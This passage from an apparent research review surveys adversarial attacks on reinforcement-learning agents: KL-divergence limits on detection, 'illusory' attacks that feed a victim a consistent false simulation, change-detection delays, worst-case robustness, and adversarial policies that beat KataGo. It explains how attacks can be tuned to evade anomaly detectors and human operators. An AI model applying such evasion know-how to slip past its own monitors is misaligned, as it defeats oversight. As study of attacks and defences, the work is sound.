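At a false-alarm rate of 3%, a divergence of 1 nat limits the detection rate to about 69%. The limit falls to about 17% at 0.1 nats and about 6% at 0.01 nats. At zero divergence, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, so the detector is no better than raising alarms at random. These limits hold for any existing or future detector that sees the same sequence.

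### An attack with a limit on its detectability

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, build this limit into the attacker's problem:

minimise E[G under attack], subject to KL( normal trajectories || attacked trajectories ) ≤ ε_KL

A trajectory is the sequence of observations that the victim receives and actions that it takes. Franzmeyer and colleagues write ε_KL as ε. It limits how much an attack may change the probabilities of whole trajectories and is separate from the perturbation bound, which limits the change to each observation. They call an attack with ε_KL = 0 a perfect illusory attack.

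Their smallest example has one step. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. The victim observes the state and chooses one of two actions, and the episode ends. Without an attack, the expected return is 1. An unconstrained attacker always reports the wrong state, which lowers the expected return to 0. But the victim now observes A in two thirds of episodes instead of one third, and an operator who counts the observations will eventually notice the change.

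A perfect illusory attack preserves how often the victim observes each state. The attacker always reports B when the state is A. This alone would leave the victim with no observations of A, so the attacker also reports A in half of the episodes that start in B. The victim then observes A in a third of the episodes, as it would without an attack, although the report is wrong in two thirds of them. The expected return is 1/6.

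These returns determine how much each mistake loses. If a mistake loses L_A in state A and L_B in state B, then

(1/3)L_A + (2/3)L_B = 1 and (1/3)L_A + (1/3)L_B = 5/6

so L_A = 2 and L_B = 1/2. Rewards of 2 for the right action in A, 1/2 for the right action in B and 0 for any mistake would, for illustration, produce all three returns. The undetectable attack leaves a third of the episodes alone, but those all start in B, where a mistake loses little. It therefore destroys five sixths of the return. If a mistake lost 1 in both states, the same attack would destroy only two thirds.

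### Four control tasks and one detector

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested these attacks on four simulated tasks in which each observation has at most 17 numbers. In CartPole the victim balances a pole on a cart, in Pendulum it swings a pendulum upright, and in HalfCheetah and Hopper it makes a robot move forward.

The perfect attacks exploit a symmetry in the starting states. The attacker mirrors the start, so that a pole leaning slightly left appears to lean slightly right. The attacker then runs a simulation from this false start, feeds it the victim's commands and shows the victim only the simulation. The simulated pole obeys the laws of physics and responds to the victim's commands, while the real pole falls over.

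For the constrained attacks, with ε_KL above zero, they trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and penalised departures from the environment's dynamics. The algorithm raises the penalty's weight when the departures exceed the limit and lowers it otherwise. The main comparison attack, SA-MDP, also uses a trained attacker but limits only the size of each change.

The detector gives each step an anomaly score, and a running total of the scores triggers the alarm. Franzmeyer and colleagues set the detector to flag 3% of unattacked episodes. The table shows the victim's return and, in brackets, the share of episodes flagged, from 200 episodes for each of five random seeds. The perturbation bounds are relative to normalised observations.

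| Task | No attack | SA-MDP, bound 0.05 | SA-MDP, bound 0.2 | Constrained, bound 0.2 | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −797 (76%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (81%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,571 (100%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | 144 (87%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

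Cutting the perturbation bound by three quarters made SA-MDP only somewhat harder to detect. Another standard attack, tested in CartPole with a bound of 0.05, did even worse. It lowered the return only from 500 to 485, but the detector still flagged 87% of its episodes. The perfect attacks, which have no effective perturbation bound, caused alarms about as often as normal operation did, as the theory predicts.

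The results for the constrained attacks are harder to interpret. During training, Franzmeyer and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the squared distance between each observation and the one the dynamics predict, averaged over the last 50 steps. This substitute is reasonable in a noisy environment, but the standard versions of these simulators are deterministic after the random start. Any departure from the predicted observation is therefore impossible in normal operation, and the exact divergence is infinite. A detector with a copy of the simulator could catch the constrained attacks almost immediately. Their low detection rates reflect the limits of this learned detector, and only the perfect attacks have a theoretical guarantee.

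The 0% detection rate for HalfCheetah is also a little suspicious. The detector flagged about 3.1% of normal episodes, so an attack that never causes an alarm does not look normal either. An operator could add a second threshold to flag episodes with unusually low anomaly scores.

### Giving the attacker nothing for a detected episode

By return alone, SA-MDP with a bound of 0.2 is the best attack in every row of the table. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore also report a detection-adjusted score, which sets the attacker's gain to zero in every flagged episode:

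adjusted score = damage × (1 − detection rate)

They normalise the damage for each task, but the effect is visible in raw points. In Pendulum with a bound of 0.05, SA-MDP lowers the return by 608 points, but the detector flags 76.3% of its episodes. Multiplying the damage by the share of episodes that are not flagged leaves 144 points. The constrained attack lowers the return by only 335 points, but the detector flags none of its episodes, so all 335 count. With a bound of 0.2, the same calculation gives zero for SA-MDP and about 762 for the constrained attack.

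The adjustment makes sense if the operator can respond in time. In CartPole, however, SA-MDP brings the pole down after about nine steps, so an alarm at the ninth step would come too late. The attacker still scores nothing for that episode. The adjustment can also be too generous to the attacker, because detection may lead to a lasting loss of access, which is a greater loss than one episode's damage. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe the adjustment as a middle ground between an operator who does nothing and one who pursues the attacker.

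Multiplying the two averages is exact only if damage and detection are uncorrelated across episodes. If the most destructive episodes are also the easiest to detect, the product overstates what the attacker achieves. A direct calculation would set the damage to zero in each flagged episode and then average over all episodes.

Detection matters partly because other defences may not work against large perturbations. With a bound of 0.2, SA-MDP's normalised damage was 87% against an undefended victim. It was still 72% when the victim smoothed out perturbations by adding random noise to its observations, and 79% when the victim had trained against an attacker.

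### Whether people notice

Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran a study with ten graduate-level students. Each student watched videos of normal Pendulum and CartPole runs, then judged whether each of 42 clips showed the same system as before. The clips lasted 100 frames for Pendulum and 10 for CartPole, and the attacks had a bound of 0.2.

The students called 81% of the SA-MDP clips suspicious, but only 32% of the constrained-attack clips. They also called 34% of the unattacked clips suspicious, a false-alarm rate more than ten times the detector's. Still, they could clearly distinguish the standard attacks from normal runs.

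The evidence that people can't detect the constrained attacks is weaker. Franzmeyer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from normal clips, but that doesn't prove the two look the same. The reported percentages are consistent with about 108 judgements for each kind of clip. If those judgements were independent, the study could have missed a real difference of about ten percentage points. The Pendulum attack in the study also had a penalty on its largest departure from the dynamics, so it differed slightly from the attack used to test the automatic detector. The students knew nothing about adversarial attacks, and a trained operator with a longer video might do better.

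### What the attacker needs to know

The attacker in these experiments knows the environment's transition function and can sample the victim's behaviour before the attack. Training each attack took four million environment steps. The constrained attacks took 10 hours to train in the simpler tasks and 20 in the others, compared with 6 and 12 for SA-MDP. Once trained, both need only one network pass per step of the attack. A perfect attack needs no training, but the attacker has to run a faithful simulation alongside the victim.

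The attacker must also control every sensor that could reveal the truth. In CartPole, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained victims with one source of observations that the attacker couldn't alter. This made the victims much harder to attack if the source was informative enough, and a true reading of the pole helped more than a true reading of the cart. In a car, a separate, secure speed sensor could expose a false camera image. All of these tests took place in simulation, so they don't show whether an attacker could keep up a consistent false scene for a real vehicle.

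### How long an attack can go on

A statistical difference too slight to notice in ten observations may be obvious in ten thousand. Russo and Proutiere relate KL divergence to detection time using the theory of quickest change detection, the study of how soon an observer can detect a change in a random process.

The operator can keep a running sum of ln(Q/P), adding one term for each new observation. During an attack, each term is on average D = KL(attacked || normal) per step. In normal operation, the terms are negative on average, and the chance that the sum ever reaches ln(1/α) is at most α. If the operator sets the alarm threshold at that value, the sum needs roughly this many steps to reach it:

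steps to detection ≈ ln(1/α) / KL(attacked || normal) per step

With α at 0.03 and a divergence of 0.01 nats per step, this gives 3.5/0.01, or about 350 steps. A car that makes ten decisions a second would drive for about 35 seconds before the alarm went off.

The lorry example shows how much detection depends on the operator's model. If the operator's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, an attack that moves a reading a distance d from the prediction adds d²/(2σ²) nats. In the zigzag attack, d is 10 centimetres for an operator who expects each reading to be 20 centimetres less than the last. If the standard deviation is 1 centimetre, each altered reading adds 50 nats and one is enough for detection. If it is 70 centimetres, each adds about 0.01 nats and detection takes about 350 readings. The perturbation bound is 5 centimetres in both cases.

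The formula favours the operator by assuming that they know both the normal dynamics and the attacker's strategy exactly. It also assumes that the attack is under way when the test begins, that every step adds about the same amount of evidence, and that α is the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. The result is an approximate average, so some attacks will last much longer.

The operator doesn't know when an attack will begin, so a CUSUM test resets its running sum to zero whenever the sum would become negative. The operator chooses the average time T between false alarms, and the detection delay is about ln(T)/D. For one false alarm a day at ten decisions a second, T is 864,000 steps. At 0.01 nats per step, detection takes about 1,370 steps, or more than two minutes. Russo and Proutiere use a result showing that no other test has a shorter worst-case delay when false alarms are very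 rare.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also limit the divergence in the opposite direction from the one the formula uses, and a small value in one direction doesn't guarantee a small value in the other. Suppose an attacker replaces 1% of readings with a value that never occurs normally. KL(normal || attacked) is only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per step. KL(attacked || normal) is infinite, so the formula predicts immediate detection, but the operator actually waits an average of 100 steps for the first impossible value, which makes the attack certain. Russo and Proutiere exclude such cases by allowing only attacks whose results could also occur in normal operation.

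In the one-step example, the divergence of the unconstrained attack is (1/3) ln 2 in both directions, or about 0.23 nats per episode. With α at 0.03, an operator would need about 15 episodes to detect it. Evidence also accumulates against a constrained attacker who returns for more episodes, unless the attack is perfect and has zero divergence. A divergence of 0.1 nats per episode is hard to notice in one episode, but over 35 episodes it adds up to 3.5 nats, which is enough on average to raise an alarm.

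### Altered commands and hostile neighbours

Russo and Proutiere study attacks on the control channel, where the attacker changes the victim's command before it takes effect. The victim can observe the true state and its own command, but not the command the system received. Its only evidence of an attack is an unusual response from the system, such as a car turning more sharply than commanded.

They measure this evidence by an information rate, I, which is the average KL(attacked next state || normal next state). The attacker lowers the victim's reward while keeping I below a limit. This problem is hard to solve directly, so they limit an upper bound on I instead, which makes the problem a linear program. The best attack is generally random, because mixing several false commands produces next states that look more like ordinary noise than if the attacker always made the same change in the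 same state.

They tested the method on a stock-ordering problem with uncertain demand. One attacker could change each order by at most three units, and another had an information limit of 0.21 nats per step. The two attacks did similar damage, but an optimal detector took about three times as long to detect the one with the information limit. That attack was still not well hidden, because the formula for detection time gives only about 17 steps at 0.21 nats per step and α = 0.03. The experiments covered this problem and a small linear system, not deep reinforcement learning.

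Russo and Proutiere give a second linear program, which minimises the upper bound on I while keeping the victim's average reward at or below a chosen level. It therefore finds the least detectable attack that does that much damage. An operator could use it to compare two policies and choose the one on which an equally damaging attack is easier to detect.

An attacker may also control another agent in the environment, such as a drone near an airport or an opponent in a game, without tampering with the observations or the commands. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) study this kind of attack in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*. At each step, the agent follows the attacker's policy with probability ε_π and its normal policy otherwise. The attack budget ε_π therefore measures partial control of another agent, unlike the perturbation bound and ε_KL. In simulated sumo wrestling, Liu and colleagues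 report much stealthier behaviour than that of unconstrained attacks with the same winning rate.

They prove that a small ε_π limits how much the attack changes the distribution of visited states. The total change is at most

2γε_π / (1 − γ)

on a scale where 2 means that the two distributions don't overlap at all. This guarantee is weak when the victim plans far ahead. With γ at 0.99 and control of 1% of the steps, the limit is 1.98. To guarantee a change of no more than 0.1, the attacker could control only about one step in 2,000. The actual change may be far smaller, since the formula covers the worst case.

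Partial control also limits one direction of the KL divergence. The other agent keeps at least 1 − ε_π of its normal probability for every action, so KL(normal || attacked) is at most −ln(1 − ε_π), or about 0.01 nats per step at 1% control. KL(attacked || normal) has no such limit, because the attacker can use that 1% for a manoeuvre that the agent would never normally make. The operator may recognise such a manoeuvre the first time it happens.

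Liu and colleagues point out that the environment still follows its usual rules, so a check for broken physics would find nothing. The attack changes the environment as the victim experiences it, which includes the other agent's behaviour, so an operator needs a model of that agent to detect the attack.

### What other measures of stealth leave out

Many papers measure stealth without a detector. *CIVA*, the August 2026 attack on world-model agents, reports two such measures. TempAbs is the average change in the perturbation from one frame to the next, so a lower value means a steadier perturbation. SSIM compares the structure of the clean and perturbed images and equals 1 if they are identical. In the Walker Walk task, *CIVA* has a TempAbs of 0.65 and an SSIM of 0.71. The attack by Franzmeyer and colleagues has a TempAbs of 10.97 and an SSIM of 0.45, so it looks much less stealthy.

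But the operator doesn't see the perturbation separately. If an attacker shows the victim a consistent false scene, the perturbation is the difference between the false scene and the true one. TempAbs penalises this attack because the difference changes whenever either scene moves. A fixed pattern gets a perfect TempAbs of 0 even if it is obvious. In the same paper's tests on Pong, a fixed pattern had the lowest SSIM of all the attacks, 0.34.

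The main comparison in *CIVA* includes no detector, so it can't show which attack an operator would notice first. It also limits every attack to a perturbation of 24/255, which is too small to replace one scene with another. This may be why the attack by Franzmeyer and colleagues performed poorly in this comparison.

*CIVA* also reports Action-KL, which is easy to confuse with a measure of detectability. It compares the victim's action probabilities on the clean and perturbed versions of the same image, and the paper treats a high value as a sign of a strong attack. An operator who sees only the perturbed image can't calculate it. Action-KL also doesn't reliably predict damage. In Walker Walk, PA-AD had the highest Action-KL, 1.35, but did less damage than *CIVA*, which had an Action-KL of 1.13.

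The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Huang and colleagues use for SEBA, ignores the order of the images. The table uses hypothetical attacks to show how FID, perturbation bounds and sequence tests can give different results. Its FID column applies to image collections large enough for chance differences to average out.

| What the victim receives | Change to each image | FID | Best test on observations and actions |
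|---|---|---|---|
| True images with slight flickering noise | Small | Above zero | Detects the attack if the noise stands out from normal prediction errors |
| Genuine images in random order | Large | Near zero | Detects the attack almost at once |
| A recording of another normal drive | Large | Near zero | Detects the attack when the car steers and the view doesn't respond |
| A perfect simulation from a false but normal start | Large | Near zero | No better than chance |

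A perturbation bound ranks the flickering noise as the stealthiest of these attacks, even though an accurate model of the road could expose it within seconds. FID can't distinguish between the attacks in the last three rows, although two of them are easy to detect. A sequence test can, because it checks both the order of the images and how they change in response to the victim's actions.

Sequence tests are hard to use in practice because KL divergence is very hard to estimate from data. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite an error for the underlying probability estimates that shrinks with the number of samples N as N^(−4/(4+d)), where d is the number of values in an observation. Halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data when an observation has one value and 38 times as much when it has 17. For a 12,288-value image in *CIVA*, the data would have to double more than 3,000 times. Researchers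 who attack image-based policies can therefore seldom report the divergence, but they can report how often a named detector catches the attack, at what false-alarm rate and after how many steps.

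## Two objections to judging security by attack budgets

The measures described so far all assume that the attacker has limited resources, such as time steps, queries or chances to act without raising an alarm. Some researchers object that a defender should never rely on such limits. Others object that few real attackers use the attack methods being measured, so counting steps and queries does little to protect anyone.

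### Why defenders test against full access

A cap on queries protects a policy only while the attacker has no private copy of it, and attackers can obtain copies. The misconfigured server described in the review by Eykholt and colleagues, which belonged to the facial recognition company Clearview AI, exposed the information needed to obtain a model. A manufacturer that sells cars with a policy on board also supplies a copy with every car.

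Work on image classifiers gave researchers another reason to assume a strong attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven. Some defences only make gradients useless to standard attacks, so a different attack can still succeed. As quoted by Eykholt and colleagues, the paper also argues that researchers shouldn't artificially limit an adversary's computing power, for example to fewer than several thousand iterations. By that standard, it makes no difference to a defender whether an attack takes 400 queries or 4 million.

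### The worst case as a decision problem

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the worst case for DRL with a model they call the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. When the environment is in state s, the adversary shows the victim another observation ŝ from a permitted set B(s), usually everything within the perturbation bound ε. The victim acts on ŝ, but the next state and the reward depend on s. For a fixed policy π, the expected return under the strongest adversary satisfies

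Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′) ]

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of the next state s′. For each permitted observation, the adversary works out which actions the victim would take. It then chooses the observation that gives the victim the lowest expected return, assuming an equally strong attack at every later step. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying this equation repeatedly converges to a single answer, so in a small environment a researcher can calculate the worst-case return exactly.

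An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy at least as good as any random one, but in this model there may not be one. In a three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, the policy that is optimal without an attack collects no reward under attack, because the adversary makes one state look like another. A policy that chooses at random in every state still collects some reward, since false observations don't affect its choices. There may also be no single policy that is best in every state.

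They also limit how much return the adversary can destroy:

largest loss ≤ 2 ( 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ) × R_max × D

R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value. D is the largest total variation distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the victim's action probabilities on a true observation and on a permitted false one. When γ is 0.99, the limit multiplies D by about 19,800 R_max. The return can't vary by more than 200 R_max, so the limit is only informative if D is below about 1%. The limit is more useful as a reason for the training method of Zhang and colleagues, which penalises the policy for changing its actions when the observation changes slightly.

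The penalty helped considerably in the simulated Humanoid task, where the strongest attack tested cut an ordinary policy's return from 5,271 to 884. The policy trained with the penalty scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under that attack. Simply training on attacked observations worked badly. In the Hopper task, a policy trained under attack half of the time scored only 174 without an attack, compared with 3,168 for ordinary training.

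Zhang and colleagues also interpret the adversary in this model as the worst possible measurement error, such as a GPS error that sends a car into a wall, so an operator with no enemies might still want to know the worst-case return. However, ordinary errors are much less harmful than the worst ones. Random perturbations within the same bound lowered the Hopper policy's return only to 2,915, while the strongest attack lowered it to 734.

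### Searching for the strongest attack

To find the worst case in a larger environment, a researcher can train the adversary by reinforcement learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) did this with an attack now known as SA-RL. If the observations are images, the adversary has to choose a change for every pixel at every step, which makes learning very slow.

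*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) shrinks this search with PA-AD, the white-box attack that needed 4 million victim queries in SEBA's comparison. A false observation does harm only through the victim's actions, so PA-AD searches over changes to the policy instead of the image. That search is smaller because an Atari game has at most 18 actions but thousands of pixels.

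PA-AD divides the work between a "director" and an "actor". At each step, the director sees the true state and chooses a direction d, which consists of one number per action, with the numbers adding up to zero. For a driving policy, d might shift probability from braking to steering left. The actor then uses the victim's gradients to look for the observation ŝ within ε of s that

maximises ‖π(· | ŝ) − π(· | s)‖, with π(· | ŝ) − π(· | s) pointing in direction d

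The director's reward is the negative of the victim's, so it learns which directions do the most damage over a whole episode. It can lead the victim into a trap several steps away, which an attack that plans only one step ahead would miss. If the victim always takes its highest-rated action, the director chooses an action rather than a direction, and the actor tries to force the victim to take it.

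Sun, Zheng and colleagues prove that there is an optimal attack that always pushes the policy as far as the bound allows in its chosen direction. The director therefore only has to learn directions, and a perfect director and a perfect actor together give the strongest possible attack. In practice, the director may not find the best strategy, and the actor solves its problem only approximately. In the HalfCheetah task, SA-RL lowered the victim's return to −660 and PA-AD only to −356, so PA-AD had not found the strongest attack there.

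The next table shows results for the Hopper task with ε = 0.075. Both papers report the same return and spread without an attack, so their results apparently come from the same policy.

| Attack | Return reported by Zhang and colleagues | Return reported by Sun, Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 3,167 |
| Random changes | 2,915 | 2,101 |
| MAD, which pushes the action far from normal | 1,505 | 1,410 |
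| RS, which uses a Q function learned by the attacker | 779 | 794 |
| SA-RL | – | 636 |
| PA-AD | – | 160 |

An attack can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as its result. The same problem affects defended policies. In the Ant task, a policy trained against a learned adversary scored 3,765 under SA-RL but only 220 under PA-AD. Another, trained with the penalty proposed by Zhang and colleagues, scored 2,511 under SA-RL and −1,296 under PA-AD. Testing these policies only with SA-RL would have greatly overestimated their robustness, which is the best argument for using the strongest attack available.

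Sun, Zheng and colleagues also trained policies against PA-AD, and their Ant policy scored 2,986 under that attack. But their Hopper policy scored lower under SA-RL (1,529) than under PA-AD (2,521), so a robustness test needs several strong attacks.

### Robustness tests in 2025 and 2026

New attacks, including SEBA in 2025 and *CIVA* in 2026, are still commonly compared with PA-AD. Tests of defences can use much weaker attacks. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) protects a simulated driving agent by averaging the outputs of three filters that try to remove perturbations from its observations. In the highway scenario, FGSM raised the collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50, and the filters reduced it to 0.09.

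They tested only FGSM, and their algorithm calculates each perturbation from the unprotected policy, as if the attacker didn't know about the filters. An attacker with full access would take the filters into account, so the test doesn't establish how well the filters would work in the worst case. The result is still relevant to an attacker who has a copy of the policy but doesn't know how the car processes its sensor data.

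### What the worst case leaves undecided

No attacker who stays within a given perturbation bound can cause more than the worst-case loss for that bound, however many steps or queries the attacker uses. If an operator could prove that this loss was acceptable, the number of steps or queries needed for an attack within the bound wouldn't matter. But many policies fail completely in the worst case. PA-AD reduced agents for Pong, RoadRunner and Tutankham to the lowest possible scores, and comparing worst-case scores can't help an operator choose between policies that all score the minimum.

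It can also favour the wrong policy. Suppose an attacker with full access can destroy 1,000 points of policy A's return, and one without it can destroy 900. For policy B, the losses are 1,500 and 200. Policy A has the better worst case. But if p is the probability that an attacker has full access, the expected losses are

A: 900 + 100p  B: 200 + 1,300p

so B is the better choice unless p is above about 58%. To estimate p, the operator has to consider how likely a leak is and what an attacker can afford, which the worst-case test deliberately leaves out.

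The worst-case approach also has a budget. Zhang and colleagues limit the adversary to the set B(s) because unlimited changes could make the problem trivial, so the result depends heavily on ε. For one Pong agent, Sun, Zheng and colleagues set ε at 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a twentieth of one grey level. If a system rounds its camera images to whole grey levels, the perturbation disappears, so the attacker would have to change the numbers inside the program after any rounding. In 12 of their 13 Atari tests, ε was smaller than one grey level. These tests are good evidence that the networks are fragile, but much weaker evidence that anyone could exploit this through a camera.

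### How attackers work outside the laboratory

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics to defeat machine-learning systems. In February 2023, they reported finding no incident caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI.

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined data from a working phishing detector that uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the others, they found techniques that attackers had used for decades. Eykholt and colleagues list these techniques as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

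This evidence could easily miss skilled attackers. The detector might classify an optimised phishing page as harmless with high confidence, so the page wouldn't be among the uncertain cases. An incident database includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues are cautious about whether real attackers compute gradients, and end their presentation with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

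Their analysis of a 2021 contest shows more directly how query counts can miss human work. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team made 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team made 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their own expertise, so the attack with fewer queries may well have taken more human work. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none included people's time. The evaluations of attacks on DRL policies in the earlier sections also leave out people's time.

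Eykholt and colleagues examine the assumptions behind an attack on a system that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse with full access to the detection model. Even the version in which the attacker knows only part of the access log assumes knowledge of about 24,700 requests a week, whereas they estimate that a doctor working every day would observe about 140. Someone in the IT department might know the rest, but could probably bypass the detector. Eykholt and colleagues argue that reviewers accept such assumptions in attack papers and then expect defences to withstand the resulting attacks almost perfectly. At two major security conferences in 2023, they counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences.

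Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, similarly point out that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice the models are parts of larger systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the criticism for network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't normally query. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model.

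But an attacker can search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. This attacker still needs feedback from the system or a copy of it, so the number of queries still matters.

None of these case studies involves DRL. The criticism probably applies to a policy that runs only inside a car, because an outsider cannot easily query it. The criticism is less convincing for a program that anyone can download.

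### Beating a Go program with legal moves

KataGo is such a program. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could place stones or pass, like any other player. During training and play, it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

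The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules being used. Its training took 20.4 GPU days, or 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

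The researchers trained a second attacker against the protected version of KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU days, or 14% of the GPU days used to train KataGo. The table gives the attacker's results against KataGo without the passing rule. A visit is roughly one position that KataGo examines before choosing a move.

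| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The last two rates are imprecise because they come from only 50 games each. For 10 million visits, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 84%. Still, with 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

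People can copy the strategy. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the strategy against several Go programs. The trained attacker itself won only 6.1% of its games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, probably because it predicted their replies as if they were KataGo.

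KataGo sees the true board, so the perturbation bound ε and the number of attacked steps are both zero. A worst-case test that alters observations would not cover this weakness. Zhang and colleagues explicitly distinguish their model from games in which an opponent changes the true state, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* makes the same distinction. As with the attacks by Liu and colleagues, an operator could detect the attack on KataGo only with a model of how the other player normally behaves.

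The resources the attack requires also depend on who carries it out. Wang and colleagues needed thousands of GPU days to discover the strategy, but a strong player can now learn it from published games without any preparatory queries. This partly supports Apruzzese and colleagues, since the final attack is a simple tactic a person can carry out. But players had used KataGo since 2019, and apparently nobody exploited this weakness until researchers found it with a compute-intensive automated search.

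KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU days, and it won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. The developers added more attack positions to the training, but another new attacker still won 56% at 65,536 visits. These defences failed by a worst-case standard, but they had some effect on the computing power an attack required. Wang and colleagues found that their attacker needed more computing power for each gain in win rate than it had needed against the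 original KataGo.

### Evidence from physical and deployed systems

The games on the public server are unusual because they tested a DRL system where people use it. Researchers tested PA-AD, SEBA, *CIVA* and the attacks by Franzmeyer and colleagues only in simulators and video games. The table separates these kinds of evidence.

| Setting | Example | Did it involve a DRL policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | FGSM causes collisions on a simulated highway | Yes |
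| Test on a live service | A researcher beats a KataGo bot on a public server | Yes |
| Physical test | Altered road signs mislead an image classifier | No |
| Real incident | Fraudsters deceive a facial recognition system | No |

The road-sign example comes from a 2018 study led by Eykholt, which a later critique by Eykholt and colleagues cites as an example of attackers who somehow have highly privileged access to the model. Mohan and colleagues mention research on altered sensor inputs that disrupt the navigation of autonomous robots, but a misread sign or sensor causes an accident only if it changes the car's or robot's actions over time.

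In the 2018 fraud case, two people in China used high-definition photographs and a deepfake app to create lifelike images. They modified a phone to bypass the phone's camera and feed these images into the facial recognition system, and their shell company then issued fake tax invoices. Real attackers have therefore replaced a system's observations, which critics of DRL attacks often consider impractical. But the attackers controlled the phone, and an outsider rarely has that much control over someone else's car.

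There appears to be no publicly documented incident in which someone used an adversarial attack to make a deployed DRL policy fail. Such an attack could go unrecognised, though, because an operator who saw a robot fall or a car brake for no apparent reason would probably suspect a faulty sensor first.

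## Where the views conflict, tested on the same attacks

Anyone comparing these views has to use published experiments, because there are no real incidents to learn from. The table lists six attacks from three papers. The rows for SEBA, SimBA and PA-AD come from one experiment by Huang and colleagues.

| Attack and tasks | Access | Attacked steps | Preparation cost | Attack-time cost | Stealth measure | Detection rate |
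|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical point attack (Sun and colleagues), TORCS | White-box | 1 | About 20 million frames; victim queries not reported | About 400 victim evaluations per step examined | Number of attacked steps | Not reported |
| Antagonist attack (Sun and colleagues), MuJoCo | White-box | 1 to 5 | 8 million frames; victim queries not reported | Not reported | Number of attacked steps | Not reported |
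| SEBA, MuJoCo from images | Black-box | Every step | 160,000 environment steps, 800,000 victim queries | No victim queries | FID of 62 | Not reported |
| SimBA, same tasks | Black-box | Every step | None | 400 victim queries per step | FID of 78 | Not reported |
| PA-AD, same tasks | White-box | Every step | 4 million environment steps, 4 million victim queries | No victim queries | FID of 98 | Not reported |
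| Constrained attack (Franzmeyer and colleagues), four control tasks | Black-box, but with the environment's transition rule | Every step | 4 million environment steps; victim queries not reported | One pass through the attacker's network | Departure from normal dynamics | 0% to 3.7% of episodes, at 3% false alarms |

The 400 evaluations in the first row follow from the published algorithm, since Sun and colleagues don't give a count.

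The table can't show which attack is best, because the tasks, victims and perturbation bounds differ. The closest thing to a shared task is the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot used in all three papers. But Huang and colleagues' victim receives images of the robot, while Franzmeyer and colleagues' victim receives at most 17 numbers and runs for only 300 steps. Without an attack, the first victim's return is 859 and the second's is 2,595, so even these results aren't directly comparable.

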